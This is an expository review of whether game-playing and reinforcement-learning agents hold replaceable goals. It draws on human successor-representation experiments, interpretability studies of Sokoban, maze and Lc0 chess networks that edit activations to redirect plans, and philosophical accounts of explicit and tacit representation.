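An agent that uses successor features should succeed and fail in an unusual pattern, so experiments can look for that pattern in people. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) had participants move through the rooms of a castle. From the first room, participants chose one of two middle rooms, then went on to one of three final rooms with different rewards. After they had learned the best route, something changed, and they learned about the change by starting in later rooms, so they never experienced it after a choice in the first room. They then made a single choice from the first room.

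The researchers compared three changes. In the first, the reward rose in a final room where the participants' old choices would already have taken them from the less attractive middle room. In the second, it rose in a final room they had learned not to choose. The third left the rewards alone and changed which final rooms the middle rooms led to. A planner can adapt to all three changes, and an agent with stored values can adapt to none. An agent with a stored successor representation adapts only to the first, because its predictions already include the room where the reward rose.

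Of 115 people, the researchers excluded 27 who had not learned the original task. The others switched more often after the first change than after the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. They switched more often after each of the three changes than in a control condition where the best route stayed the same. A pure successor representation would not have produced any switching after the last two changes, so Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with planning. In an earlier experiment, 58 people watched sequences of pictures and rated the starting points. They also adapted more to changed rewards than to a changed layout. They took longer to answer after a change of layout, as one would expect if they had to plan then.

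*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with a larger maze and 520 participants. Its main comparison with the earlier work used 130 low-risk drinkers, who searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash. The follow-up found the same difference between rewards and layout, but its other results did not match the earlier ones.

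| Change | Stored successor representation | Momennejad and colleagues | Musial and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises where old choices led | Adapts | Most switching | Frequent switching |
| Reward rises where old choices did not lead | Does not adapt | Less switching | About as frequent as in the first row |
| Layout changes | Does not adapt | Less switching | No more than in the control condition |

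The middle row matters most for the interpretation. People who had simply learned about rewards faster than layouts would do well in the first two rows and badly in the third. The 2017 results seemed to rule out this explanation, but the 2026 results are consistent with it.

Musial and colleagues prefer another explanation. Their participants may have used a successor representation based on random choices, which they could have formed in the opening trials, when the experimenters made them take every path once. In the rat's maze, this representation would hold the average contents of the two boxes on each side, which are 2 units of food and 2.5 of water on the left and 1.5 of each on the right. A thirsty rat would then go left and find the 5 units of water, and a rat that had to avoid both food and water would go right and find the empty box. But a rat that valued food and water equally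 would also go left and get 5 units, instead of the 6 available on the right. Averaging over random choices removes the old objective from the predictions, but it assumes that the rat will make its second turn at random.

This explanation was not among those the researchers had registered in advance, and they don't claim to have identified the exact strategy. In their simulations, an ordinary successor representation produced its expected pattern in this maze only if the agent discounted later rewards heavily. When the same task took place in a virtual bar, with drinks as the reward, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers seemed to rely more on stored values.

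### Working out the objective from recent rewards

Unlike the thirsty rat, which knew its new weights, the recurrent network in the two-lever thought experiment had to infer the change from its rewards. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained real networks of this kind on games with two slot-machine arms. Each game lasted 100 pulls. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with its own probability, which was drawn at random for each game and stayed fixed during it, and otherwise gave 0. The network received its last action, the resulting reward and the number of the pull, and the researchers reset its internal state before each game.

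After 20,000 training games, the researchers froze the network's weights and tested it on 300 new games. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for the problem, but more than the optimal method. These results are for the best five of 100 training configurations, which the researchers chose on half of the test games and scored on the other half. When they left out the reward input, performance fell to chance. The network, trained by a model-free algorithm, had learned a second learning procedure that ran in its internal state.

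An experimenter can also change the network's objective through its reward input. Suppose the left arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the right arm 20%, and the experimenter passes the network 1 minus the reward. The network then receives the same inputs as in a training game where the left arm gives a reward 20% of the time and the right arm 80%, so it should settle on the right arm and collect as little actual reward as it can.

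It would work less well in the middle of a game, because in training the probabilities stayed fixed during each game. An ideal learner that assumes fixed probabilities might win 40 of its first 50 pulls on the left arm without trying the right one. If the left arm's chance of winning then dropped to 20%, the learner would need about 50 more pulls before its estimate for that arm fell below one half, and by then the game would be over. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on arms whose rewards drift during a game, which favors giving more weight to recent rewards.

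Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the prefrontal cortex works in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* cites supporting evidence from a 2023 experiment by Hattori and colleagues, in which the better choice kept reversing. Learning across sessions relied on synaptic changes in the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on ongoing activity there. The review claims fast learning with fixed weights only for new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. For example, a network trained on slot machines cannot discover from its rewards that it should now play misère chess.

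### Board-game networks that predict outcomes

A chess network like Lc0's, with separate outputs for the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, is a simple case of successor features. The three chances correspond to ψ, and the rewards of +1, 0 and -1 are the weights, which an experimenter can change.

Take a position in which a player can either trade queens or attack:

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw is worth 0 | Value if a draw is worth -1 |
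|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade queens | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | +0.10 | -0.70 |
| Attack | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.00 | -0.10 |

The player should trade queens under the ordinary rewards, but attack if it needs a win, as in the last round of a tournament. Attacking becomes the better move once a draw is worth less than -1/7.

The policy prior would not prevent the change in this case. If the priors are 0.95 for the trade and 0.05 for the attack, and the values stay as in the table, the attack gets about 745 of 800 visits with the same search settings as in the earlier AlphaZero example.

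However, these chances are still for players who are content to draw. For a player who needs to win, the true chance of a draw after trading queens would be lower than 0.80.

Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, used a more detailed output. Besides the three chances, their network predicted how many moves remained if the game ended in a win, and how many if it ended in a loss. They wanted an AlphaZero-style program to win quickly without having to decide in advance how much speed was worth. Their reward for a result was the share of recent training games that had ended worse for that player. This share changes as the program improves, and a network that predicted reward directly would keep going out of date. A network that predicts the result does not, because the program converts results into values only when it needs them. In one of their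 examples, a position has a 60% chance of a win in 11 moves, a 35% chance of a loss in 14 and a 5% chance of a draw. The program looks up the current reward for each of these results and takes the weighted average. (A move here means a turn by one player.)

They tested the method on a small game in which two chess kings try to cross a board three squares wide and nine long. In one position, one move wins in 11 turns and another in 15. If every win is worth 1, the two moves score the same. One reward rule they tried falls steadily from 1 for an instant win to 0 at the limit of 180 turns, which makes the faster win better by 4/180, or about 0.02. An experimenter could instead reward slow wins, and the same outputs would then favour the 15-turn move. But the prediction of 15 turns assumes play that isn't aimed at stalling, and a program that chose its moves to prolong the game could probably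 make it last much longer.

Schmidt and colleagues point out that their network remains usable when the reward function changes, and they suggest starting training with ordinary rewards and switching later. However, they trained a separate agent for each reward rule and did not test a frozen agent with a different rule. Their results therefore support the method for training but don't show how well a frozen network would play after a switch.

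In Go, the player with more points wins, so a program can value the margin of victory as well as the win itself. Schmidt and colleagues describe two programs that do this. KataGo gives larger rewards for larger wins, on a curve that its developer tuned by hand. SAI gives artificial bonus points to the losing side, so the leader has to extend its lead to stay ahead. Suppose one move wins by one point 90% of the time and another wins by ten points 80% of the time. A program that counts only wins plays the first. If the opponent gets five bonus points, the first move never wins and the second still wins 80% of the time, so the program plays the second. To make this change during play, the program needs an estimate that depends on the margin or the bonus, because the chance of winning under the standard score doesn't show how many of those wins would survive a five-point handicap.

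## Planning found inside model-free networks

An agent can switch objectives without retraining if its designer made the objective an input. Most model-free agents have no such input, but training could still have produced a search inside the network, and perhaps a target for that search that an experimenter can change. Researchers look for both by reading and changing the network's activations, the numbers it computes from a position to choose a move, while keeping the weights fixed.

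Changing the activations can redirect an agent without affecting its objective. The edit may change only its route, or only the place it heads for:

| Edit | Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | Maze (reach the cheese) | Chess (checkmate the opponent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the plan | Push a box to its target by a longer route | Reach the cheese by a detour | Win by a different line of play |
| To the believed location of a fixed target | Push a box to an empty square as if it were a target | Walk to an empty square as if the cheese were there | Attack an empty square as if the king stood there |
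| To what counts as success | Keep every box off the targets | Avoid the cheese | Get checkmated |

("Believed" here means the location the activations indicate.) Only changing what counts as success is equivalent to swapping +1 and -1 in the tic-tac-toe searcher's scoring rule.

### Reading a plan in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush and colleagues, examines an agent with the same design as the one that solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute. The board is eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets. For each square, each of the network's three layers holds 32 activations. These carry over from one move to the next, and the network updates them three times before every move, in steps called ticks.

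Bush and colleagues looked for planned moves with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the agent's later behaviour from its activations. One probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and another predicts the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each has five answers, the four directions and "never". The smallest probes use only the 32 activations for the given square and have 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle themselves. They did far better than similar probes that received the board instead of the activations. Drawn on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing step.

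When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the predictions became more accurate over those ticks. This suggests that the routes come from planning rather than habit alone. The routes also grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and the agent dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. This resembles bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. The researchers base this comparison on examples, so it is weaker evidence than the measured improvement over ticks.

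The plans and the benefit of extra time also appeared together during training. The researchers saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps. The copies that solved more puzzles with extra time were generally those whose activations predicted later moves well.

### Writing in a different plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these plans by writing new ones into the network. A probe's weights for the answer "right" are a list of 32 numbers, and adding that list to a square's activations strengthens "right" at that square. They designed levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They repeated the "never" edit at every step but stopped adding the direction once the agent had followed it.

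The experiment used 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. Random vectors of similar size were added for comparison.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
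| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result for boxes in layer 3, where random vectors hardly ever worked, is better evidence than the most impressive figure, 98.8%. In the comparison for that figure, the five sets of random vectors succeeded in 27.8% of levels on average, but the standard deviation was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Disturbing the short route in almost any way may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way.

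These experiments edited the agent's plan, but they could not have shown a change in its objective, because an edit counted as successful only if the agent then put every box on a target.

### How the plan starts, spreads and stops

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, took apart a network of the same type and found that they could read its plans without probes. Each layer's activations form 32 grids, or channels, with one number for each square of the board. Many channels stand for a single direction. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its route and a "right" channel on the next two:

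```
down    .       .
down    .       .
right   right   target
```

By the researchers' count, 59 of the 96 channels hold parts of the plan. When they erased what these channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

The network's weights show how it builds a route. Some weights respond to a box and activate a push away from it, while others respond to a target and activate a push that would end there. Other weights extend each piece of the route by one square per computation, favoring straight lines. Walls contribute negative numbers. When a route runs into a wall, these numbers spread back along the route and erase its last steps, which allows another route to replace it. If two directions compete for the same square, each weakens the other until one wins.

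The network stops a route from continuing past its target by adding negative numbers there, as it also does at walls and next to boxes. This local rule cancels the next square of the route, which doesn't require checking whether the puzzle has been solved.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of these activations to a Q-learner's stored values. Targets raise the activations, obstacles lower them, and the network chooses the direction with the strongest activation at each square. But the activations don't match the reward used in training, which was 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, minus 0.1 for every step. A true Q value would be lower for a longer route, but the activations don't reflect length. The network usually takes the shorter route because all routes grow at the same speed, so the shorter one connects first.

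In one level, the researchers gave the network two partly completed routes, one 7 squares long and the other 13. With two squares missing from each, it chose the longer route, even though every extra step would have reduced its reward in training. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. This is another edit to the plan, and it shows that the preference for short routes comes from the timing of the planning process, so the network has no number for route length that an experimenter could reverse to make the agent prefer long ones.

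They also measured how often an edit could change a single action the agent had chosen. Editing the channels for box routes worked 86.3% of the time, slightly better than the 82.5% they report for probes. Success rates for the agent's own route were lower, at 53.2% for channels and 20.7% for probes, in part because those channels have no effect while the agent is pushing a box. Edits to the channels that hold only the next action worked 99.7% of the time, but these channels feed almost directly into the output, so editing them is close to choosing the action for the agent.

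Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The evidence for internal planning is strong, and they found similar channels and weights in four more networks. The claim about a goal is harder to assess. The activations they call a value function rank routes, all of which lead to targets. Certain weights make targets attractive by starting routes there. The researchers describe no activation that represents "boxes belong on targets", so making this network keep boxes off the targets would probably require changing those weights, and perhaps the stopping rule too.

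They also leave some behaviour unexplained. For example, the agent sometimes alternates between two boxes to save steps, and moving it by a single square can change its plan for no obvious reason.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

A target is easier to see in the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained alongside their CoinRun agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a version trained only on mazes with the cheese in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top right diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

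Mini and colleagues don't claim to have found a search in this network, and some of its behaviour counts against one. A planner's choices would depend on the number of steps needed to reach the cheese, but this agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps.

About halfway through a maze-solving agent's network, researchers found eleven of 128 channels whose activations marked the position of the cheese. They replaced these activations with ones from other mazes and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the point where its routes separated. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese, along with some other information.

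The researchers then edited the location by hand. At this stage the network has 32,768 activations, and setting a single one of them to a high value often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the shortest path to the chosen square and averaged the probabilities of the n moves along it:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(1/n)

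In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. These scores don't measure how often the agent arrived. If every move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow the whole path only 2.6% of the time, although it might still arrive after wandering.

The score fell as the chosen square got further from the path between the agent's starting point, at the bottom left, and the top right corner. The paper plots this decline without stating its values. The edit made the square easier to reach at every distance, but when the square was far from the path, the agent often followed its old tendency instead. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent still usually went to the top right. The agent was also harder to redirect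 in larger mazes.

Putting real cheese on a square drew the agent there more reliably than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers did not find. The edits made the agent act as if the cheese were somewhere else, and anyone able to move the cheese could have achieved the same effect without changing the network.

Mini and colleagues came closer to changing the agent's preferences with what they call a cheese vector. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present, and subtracted those for the same maze without it. They then subtracted this difference while the agent moved, and in many mazes it ignored the cheese. At the starting square, that follows from arithmetic:

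with cheese - (with cheese - without cheese) = without cheese

The later layers receive exactly what they would have received from a maze without cheese. At other squares the match is approximate, and the researchers found a few mazes where the effect differed from hiding the cheese. So subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the later layers rather than making the agent avoid it. Adding the vector had no effect on how often the agent went for the cheese.

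Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent more strongly to that corner. The researchers suggest that the vector raises the priority of going there, rather than only editing a location. But subtracting it did not keep the agent away from the corner, and training had already taught the agent to go there.

### Looking ahead in a chess network

Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero) can also play from its policy network alone. The network isn't strictly model-free because, like AlphaZero's, it learned to match the share of visits a tree search gave each move. It could have learned to do this by recognizing patterns or by looking ahead.

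*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) tests for look-ahead using puzzles with one winning move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. The network keeps separate activations for each square, so the researchers could test whether the activations for h4 affect the choice of the knight move.

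Researchers made a small change to the board that affected the chess network Lc0's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed board into Lc0 while it processed the original board. In layer 10, copying the third move's destination square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square.

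The researchers also found one way this information reaches the first move. For each position, the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights, which control how much information passes from one square to another. Zeroing only the weight that links the third move's square to the first's reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could also predict the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

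These figures come from positions in which look-ahead was especially likely. Jenner and colleagues kept only the roughly 22,500 puzzles that Lc0 solved and a weaker version did not, and many of these puzzles begin with a sacrifice. The effects were smaller when the opponent's reply was to a different square than the first move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the look-ahead extends to the fifth move and, faintly, to the seventh, which is the player's fourth. It varies greatly with the type of position. The part of the network containing the influential attention weight mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. In puzzles where the first three moves all went to different squares, no single part of this kind had a strong effect.

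Cruz also examined 609 puzzles for signs that the network considers alternatives. Corrupting the squares that mattered to one line of play often made the network choose another line. Considering alternatives is closer to search than following a single line, because a search has to compare continuations. The corruption blocks one plan and the network follows another, but its objective is still to win.

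### Changing what counts as success

None of these experiments made a network pursue a new kind of outcome. The closest is another study of Lc0, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), which worked out the move the network would have played if its computation had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles that Lc0 failed, an earlier layer had already favoured the right move. The look-ahead worked much as it did in puzzles that Lc0 solved, but later layers replaced the solution, often a sacrifice, with a quieter move.

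Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favoured safe play, and tested this by steering the network against it. They took handwritten scores for features such as king safety from an old version of Stockfish. For each score c, they calculated how much the network's next move would change it on average:

preference = Σ π(m) × [c(after move m) - c(before)]

Here π(m) is the probability the network gives to move m. The researchers then found the direction in the activations that most increased this preference, and pushed the activations the opposite way. Making the network respond less to the opponent's threats worked best, raising the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the setting that worked best over all 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of a separate set of puzzles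 that an earlier layer had solved but the final layer got wrong.

This edit changed a preference without needing a new plan or a false location. But the preference was about how to win, and the edited network won more often. In 97.0% of the puzzles in the separate set, Lc0's own value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it played. The researchers also ran the search that Lc0 trains on, which gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. The steering therefore brought the network closer to its old objective.

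The result also shows that finding a search inside a network may not be enough to control the network's behavior. Even if an experimenter could give Lc0's look-ahead a new objective, the late layers might still override the moves it found, since they already override some moves that win under the original objective.

A false location can imitate a new objective if the objective is to get something to a particular place. Marking the corners as targets in the Sokoban network's activations might make it push boxes into corners, where they get stuck. But drawing targets there on the board should have the same effect, and no arrangement of false targets would give the agent the objective of keeping boxes off all targets. Similarly, misplacing the opponent's king in Lc0's activations would not make it play misère chess.

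The steering method is more flexible because c can be any score calculated from a position. An experimenter could steer Lc0 toward a score that rises as the player loses pieces. The network would probably start giving pieces away, but that alone would not show that it was now planning lines of play that lose, since the formula covers only the immediate effect of a move. The experimenter could check this with the tests that Jenner and colleagues used, by seeing whether the square of the third move now belonged to a losing line.

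## Whether passing the test shows that a goal is represented

Suppose an experimenter changes only one state inside an agent, from R to R′, and the agent's moves then suit R′ in many positions. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if the state had nothing to do with the objective. More likely, the state represented R before the change and represents R′ now.

The argument requires testing the agent in many positions because it can get a few right by accident, as the corridor agent did by always taking the lower of two stored values. The edit must also change the objective rather than a belief about the world, so changing the cheese's location in the maze network's activations doesn't qualify.

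Even with these precautions, an agent might pass the test without representing a goal, or represent a goal and fail.

### A chess program and its queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticize a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the program's play, since opponents could usually expect to chase its queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) imagines several programs that would fit the designer's description.

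| Why the queen comes out early | What would change this |
|---|---|
| During play, the program stores the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece | Replacing the stored goal |
| The program considers its weaker pieces first, but rates their opening moves as too unaggressive | Changing the order or the rating of aggression |
| The program fights for the centre with poor tactics, which lets good opponents draw the queen out | Better tactics or different opponents |
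| The program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" | Rewriting the instruction |

Cummins sets aside the case of a stored goal, because Dennett presumably meant a program that never constructs one. The program with the aggression rating and the one with poor tactics both fail the test, as they should. An experimenter who wanted them to bring out a knight instead would have nowhere to write "knight". Cummins suggests that the goal in the poor-tactics case is really the opponent's.

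The program with the instruction is harder to classify. Changing "queen" to "knight" redirects its opening in every game, so it passes the test. Yet Cummins denies that the program believes it should deploy its queen. It executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program represents the current position, since it stores a description that it can use in later reasoning, but it can't reason about the rule or weigh evidence for and against it. If engineers built the whole program into hardware, Cummins would call its rules "embodied".

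The same objection applies to the tic-tac-toe searcher. By Cummins's standard, it executes its scoring rule and represents only the resulting values. By contrast, a general game player that reads `goal(white, 100) <= line(x)` from a file stores the rule as data and could also use it to check whether a line is still possible. Both programs play the misère version correctly once someone edits the rule, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

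A defender of the test can reply that the difference between code and data matters little, because a represented goal requires only a state that stands for the objective and is used to choose actions. `reward` meets this requirement, since minimax receives it as an argument and uses it to compare moves. The test doesn't show whether the program also knows its objective, in Cummins's sense.

### Explicit and tacit representation

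*Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains Dennett's distinction between three kinds of representation. An explicit representation is physically stored in a system that can interpret and use it. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. A tacit representation is built into the system and affects how it behaves, though the system never looks it up. Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator, which answers 4 to 2 + 2 without consulting a stored rule, because engineers designed its circuits to follow arithmetic. Spitzer adds that a calculator with a lookup table would represent its sums explicitly.

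In these terms, a general game player has an explicit goal, and the best move is implicit in the goal and the rules until a search finds it. Shannon's dictionary could play identical games, but its moves are explicit and its objective is at most tacit.

The test can't always distinguish explicit contents from tacit ones, because tacit contents are sometimes easy to swap too. If a calculator looks up its answers in a table, changing one entry can make its answer to 2 + 2 wrong and leave every other sum alone. Engineers often use a single circuit for both addition and subtraction, with one control signal that selects the operation. Reversing that signal changes almost every answer, although the rules of arithmetic are still tacit in the wiring. A small edit with large effects therefore shows that the edited part controls behaviour, but not that the part describes what the behaviour achieves.

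Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued for a different criterion, that explicitness depends mainly on how quickly a system can get at information and use it (summarized in Steiner's *Mental Explicitness*, 2005). For example, the list of moves in a chess game determines where every piece stands, but a reader has to replay the game to find out, whereas a diagram shows it at once. Kirsh also warned against assuming that mental representations are like written words, which is how people tend to think of explicit information. Written words have a location, keep their meaning when moved, mean something definite and are immediately available to a reader.

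The philosopher Andy Clark added a second dimension, the variety of ways a system can use the information. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also treats explicitness as a matter of degree but keeps a requirement about structure.

Steiner objects that ease of access describes what information a system could use, which is different from what information is present in it now. He calls information explicit if a distinct structure has the function of carrying it at that moment. The structure can be spread over many neurons and share some of them with other structures. But if exactly the same neurons carry two pieces of information at the same time, neither is explicit.

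Clark and Steiner would describe AlphaZero's value network differently. The network applies its old objective to any position almost instantly, but uses it for little besides evaluating positions and suggesting moves. Clark would therefore rate the objective high on ease of use and low on range of uses. On Steiner's account, the objective isn't explicit at all, because the same weights also store what the network learned about pieces and threats. Steiner allows that information stored this way can still affect behaviour.

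### Passing without much of a goal

A thermostat passes the test more cleanly than most of the game-playing programs. If someone turns the dial from 20 degrees to 15, the heating stays off at 18 degrees, where it would previously have come on. The same edit works at every room temperature.

A defender of the test can accept that a thermostat represents a goal. The setting stands for a temperature, and the switch depends on the setting. This seems odd mainly because we expect something with a goal to know how to achieve it. If an electrician connected the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, it would keep the machine running as the room got colder. A planner with a correct model of the machine would turn it off. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, a thermostat might meet the desire criterion but not the belief criterion. The test concerns only the desire criterion, so the thermostat is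 a counterexample only to the stronger claim that passing shows goal-directed action.

A table of ready-made policies is a harder case for the test. Suppose a designer writes two of Shannon's dictionaries for tic-tac-toe, one for the ordinary game and one for the misère version, and adds a switch that selects between them. Each dictionary covers about 4,500 unfinished positions. Flipping the switch immediately produces perfect play for the other objective. But nothing in the program connects the switch to lines of three, and to make it play for a draw, the designer would have to write a third dictionary.

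A minimax search needs only a new scoring rule to pursue a different objective, and the same few lines of code work for every objective. Tic-tac-toe has 958 different finished positions, and if each can count as a win, a draw or a loss, there are 3^958 possible objectives, or about 10^457. Many of them require the same moves, but nobody could write a separate dictionary of moves for all those that don't.

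The defender's best reply is to test agents only on objectives that the designer did not plan for and the training did not cover. The two dictionaries then fail and the search passes. But the test becomes harder to run on a trained network, because the experimenter has to know what the training covered. The result also becomes a matter of degree, since goal-conditioned policies can handle some new goals that resemble the ones they were trained on.

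The reply also changes what the test detects. The switch arguably still stands for an objective, since flipping it changes the objective. But the program cannot work out moves from a description of what it should achieve. To pass with objectives it was not prepared for, an agent must have both a replaceable goal and a mechanism that can use whatever goal it is given.

### Having a goal and failing

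Suppose engineers put the tic-tac-toe searcher on a chip that nobody can rewrite. It still compares moves by scoring finished games, but an experimenter can no longer replace the scoring rule. The program still seems to represent its goal, since only the kind of memory it uses has changed.

The defender can say that the goal only has to be replaceable in principle, meaning that the chip would play differently if its scoring rule were different. This condition is too weak by itself, because Shannon's dictionary would also play for the new objective if enough of its entries were different. The defender needs to add that changing one identifiable part must be enough, while the agent's knowledge of the game stays the same, which is true of the chip but not of the dictionary.

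A system that represents a goal can also fail the test because it keeps backup copies. A planner might store its objective three times and follow the majority, as some computers do to guard against memory errors. Changing two copies would redirect all its behaviour, but changing only one would have no effect. An experimenter who had found only one copy would therefore wrongly conclude that it didn't hold the objective.

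The hardest case is a planner whose goal is spread across its weights. A network might compare outcomes using the same weights that store how the pieces move, so that no one could change how it compares them without damaging what it has learned about the rules. The Sokoban network, in which researchers found no activation for "boxes belong on targets", may be partly like this.

Defining any goal with no separate state as embodied is consistent, but it makes the claim about failing the test true by definition. It also ignores the important difference between agents that compare outcomes internally and agents that only react to positions. A planner whose goal has no separate state and a dictionary would both fail the test, although only the planner compares outcomes.

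Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals can be found in a system's internal states. They argue that different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and that even one system may have several mechanisms for it. As evidence, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

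This is weak evidence against the test, because the networks sorted data points into groups rather than choosing actions to bring something about. Shared patterns are also hard to find in raw weights, since a layer of ten hidden units can be arranged in any of about 3.6 million orders without changing the network's outputs. More importantly, someone who edits a particular agent doesn't need a code that works for every agent. Taufeeque and colleagues did find similar channels in several Sokoban networks, so mechanisms sometimes recur, but Rajcic and Søgaard are right that one can't assume they will.

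Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a 2024 experiment by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found that mouse brains track progress through a task. They interpret this to mean that the mice don't need to represent a goal explicitly to reach it. If so, some behaviour that looks goal-directed depends on a state that an experimenter can change but that doesn't represent the goal. Changing that state might make a mouse act as if it were further along in the same task.

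### Where the agent ends

In AlphaZero, the winning condition is in the code for the rules of chess. It isn't obvious whether editing this code changes the agent or its environment. Sutton and Barto count reward computation as part of the environment, because it defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. On that view, the edit changes both AlphaZero's task and the winning condition its search uses.

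It helps to separate two uses of the rule. The program that runs the match uses it to announce the result, and AlphaZero's search uses it to score simulated games. If each has its own copy, an experimenter can invert them separately. Suppose AlphaZero can give checkmate in one move:

| Rule for the match | Rule in the search | What AlphaZero does | Result of giving checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Gives checkmate | Win |
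| Inverted | Ordinary | Gives checkmate | Loss |
| Ordinary | Inverted | Avoids checkmate | Win |
| Inverted | Inverted | Avoids checkmate | Loss |

AlphaZero's behavior depends only on the copy in the search, which is a good reason to count that copy as part of the agent and the other as part of the environment. If both programs call the same function, a single edit changes both, and the experiment can't separate them.

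Cummins gives an example in which part of the information really is outside. He imagines directions to his house that mention only left and right turns, the number of houses and a parked car. The directions are correct, but nobody could work out from them where he lives without following them or using a map. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's apparent goal was to reach the coin, but "go right" led to the coin only because the level designers had put it on the right. Rajcic and Søgaard make the same point with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. If an experimenter could change "yellow" to "blue" in the mouse's brain, it would start looking for blue things. The experimenter would learn from the edit what the mouse tracks, but would have to look at the mouse's surroundings to learn why that usually leads to cheese.

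As Steiner notes, Clark and David Chalmers have argued that outside information and devices can be part of a person's mind if the person uses them in the right way. By that standard, AlphaZero's rules code is part of the agent wherever it is stored.

But if the agent's boundary is wide enough to include the training algorithm and the source of reward, the corridor agent also switches to the new objective eventually. Almost any learning system would then pass the test, given enough time. The requirement to freeze the weights prevents this, so it is partly a decision about where the agent ends.

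### Ordering results and understanding winning

Minimax would choose the same moves if a win, a draw and a loss were worth 7, 3 and 2 instead of +1, 0 and -1, because it uses only the order of the numbers. AlphaZero averages results, so the distances between the numbers also affect its choices. With the new values, a draw is equivalent to -0.6 on the usual scale, and the program would take more risks to avoid one. The numbers are connected to chess only by the scoring rule, which assigns them to positions such as checkmate.

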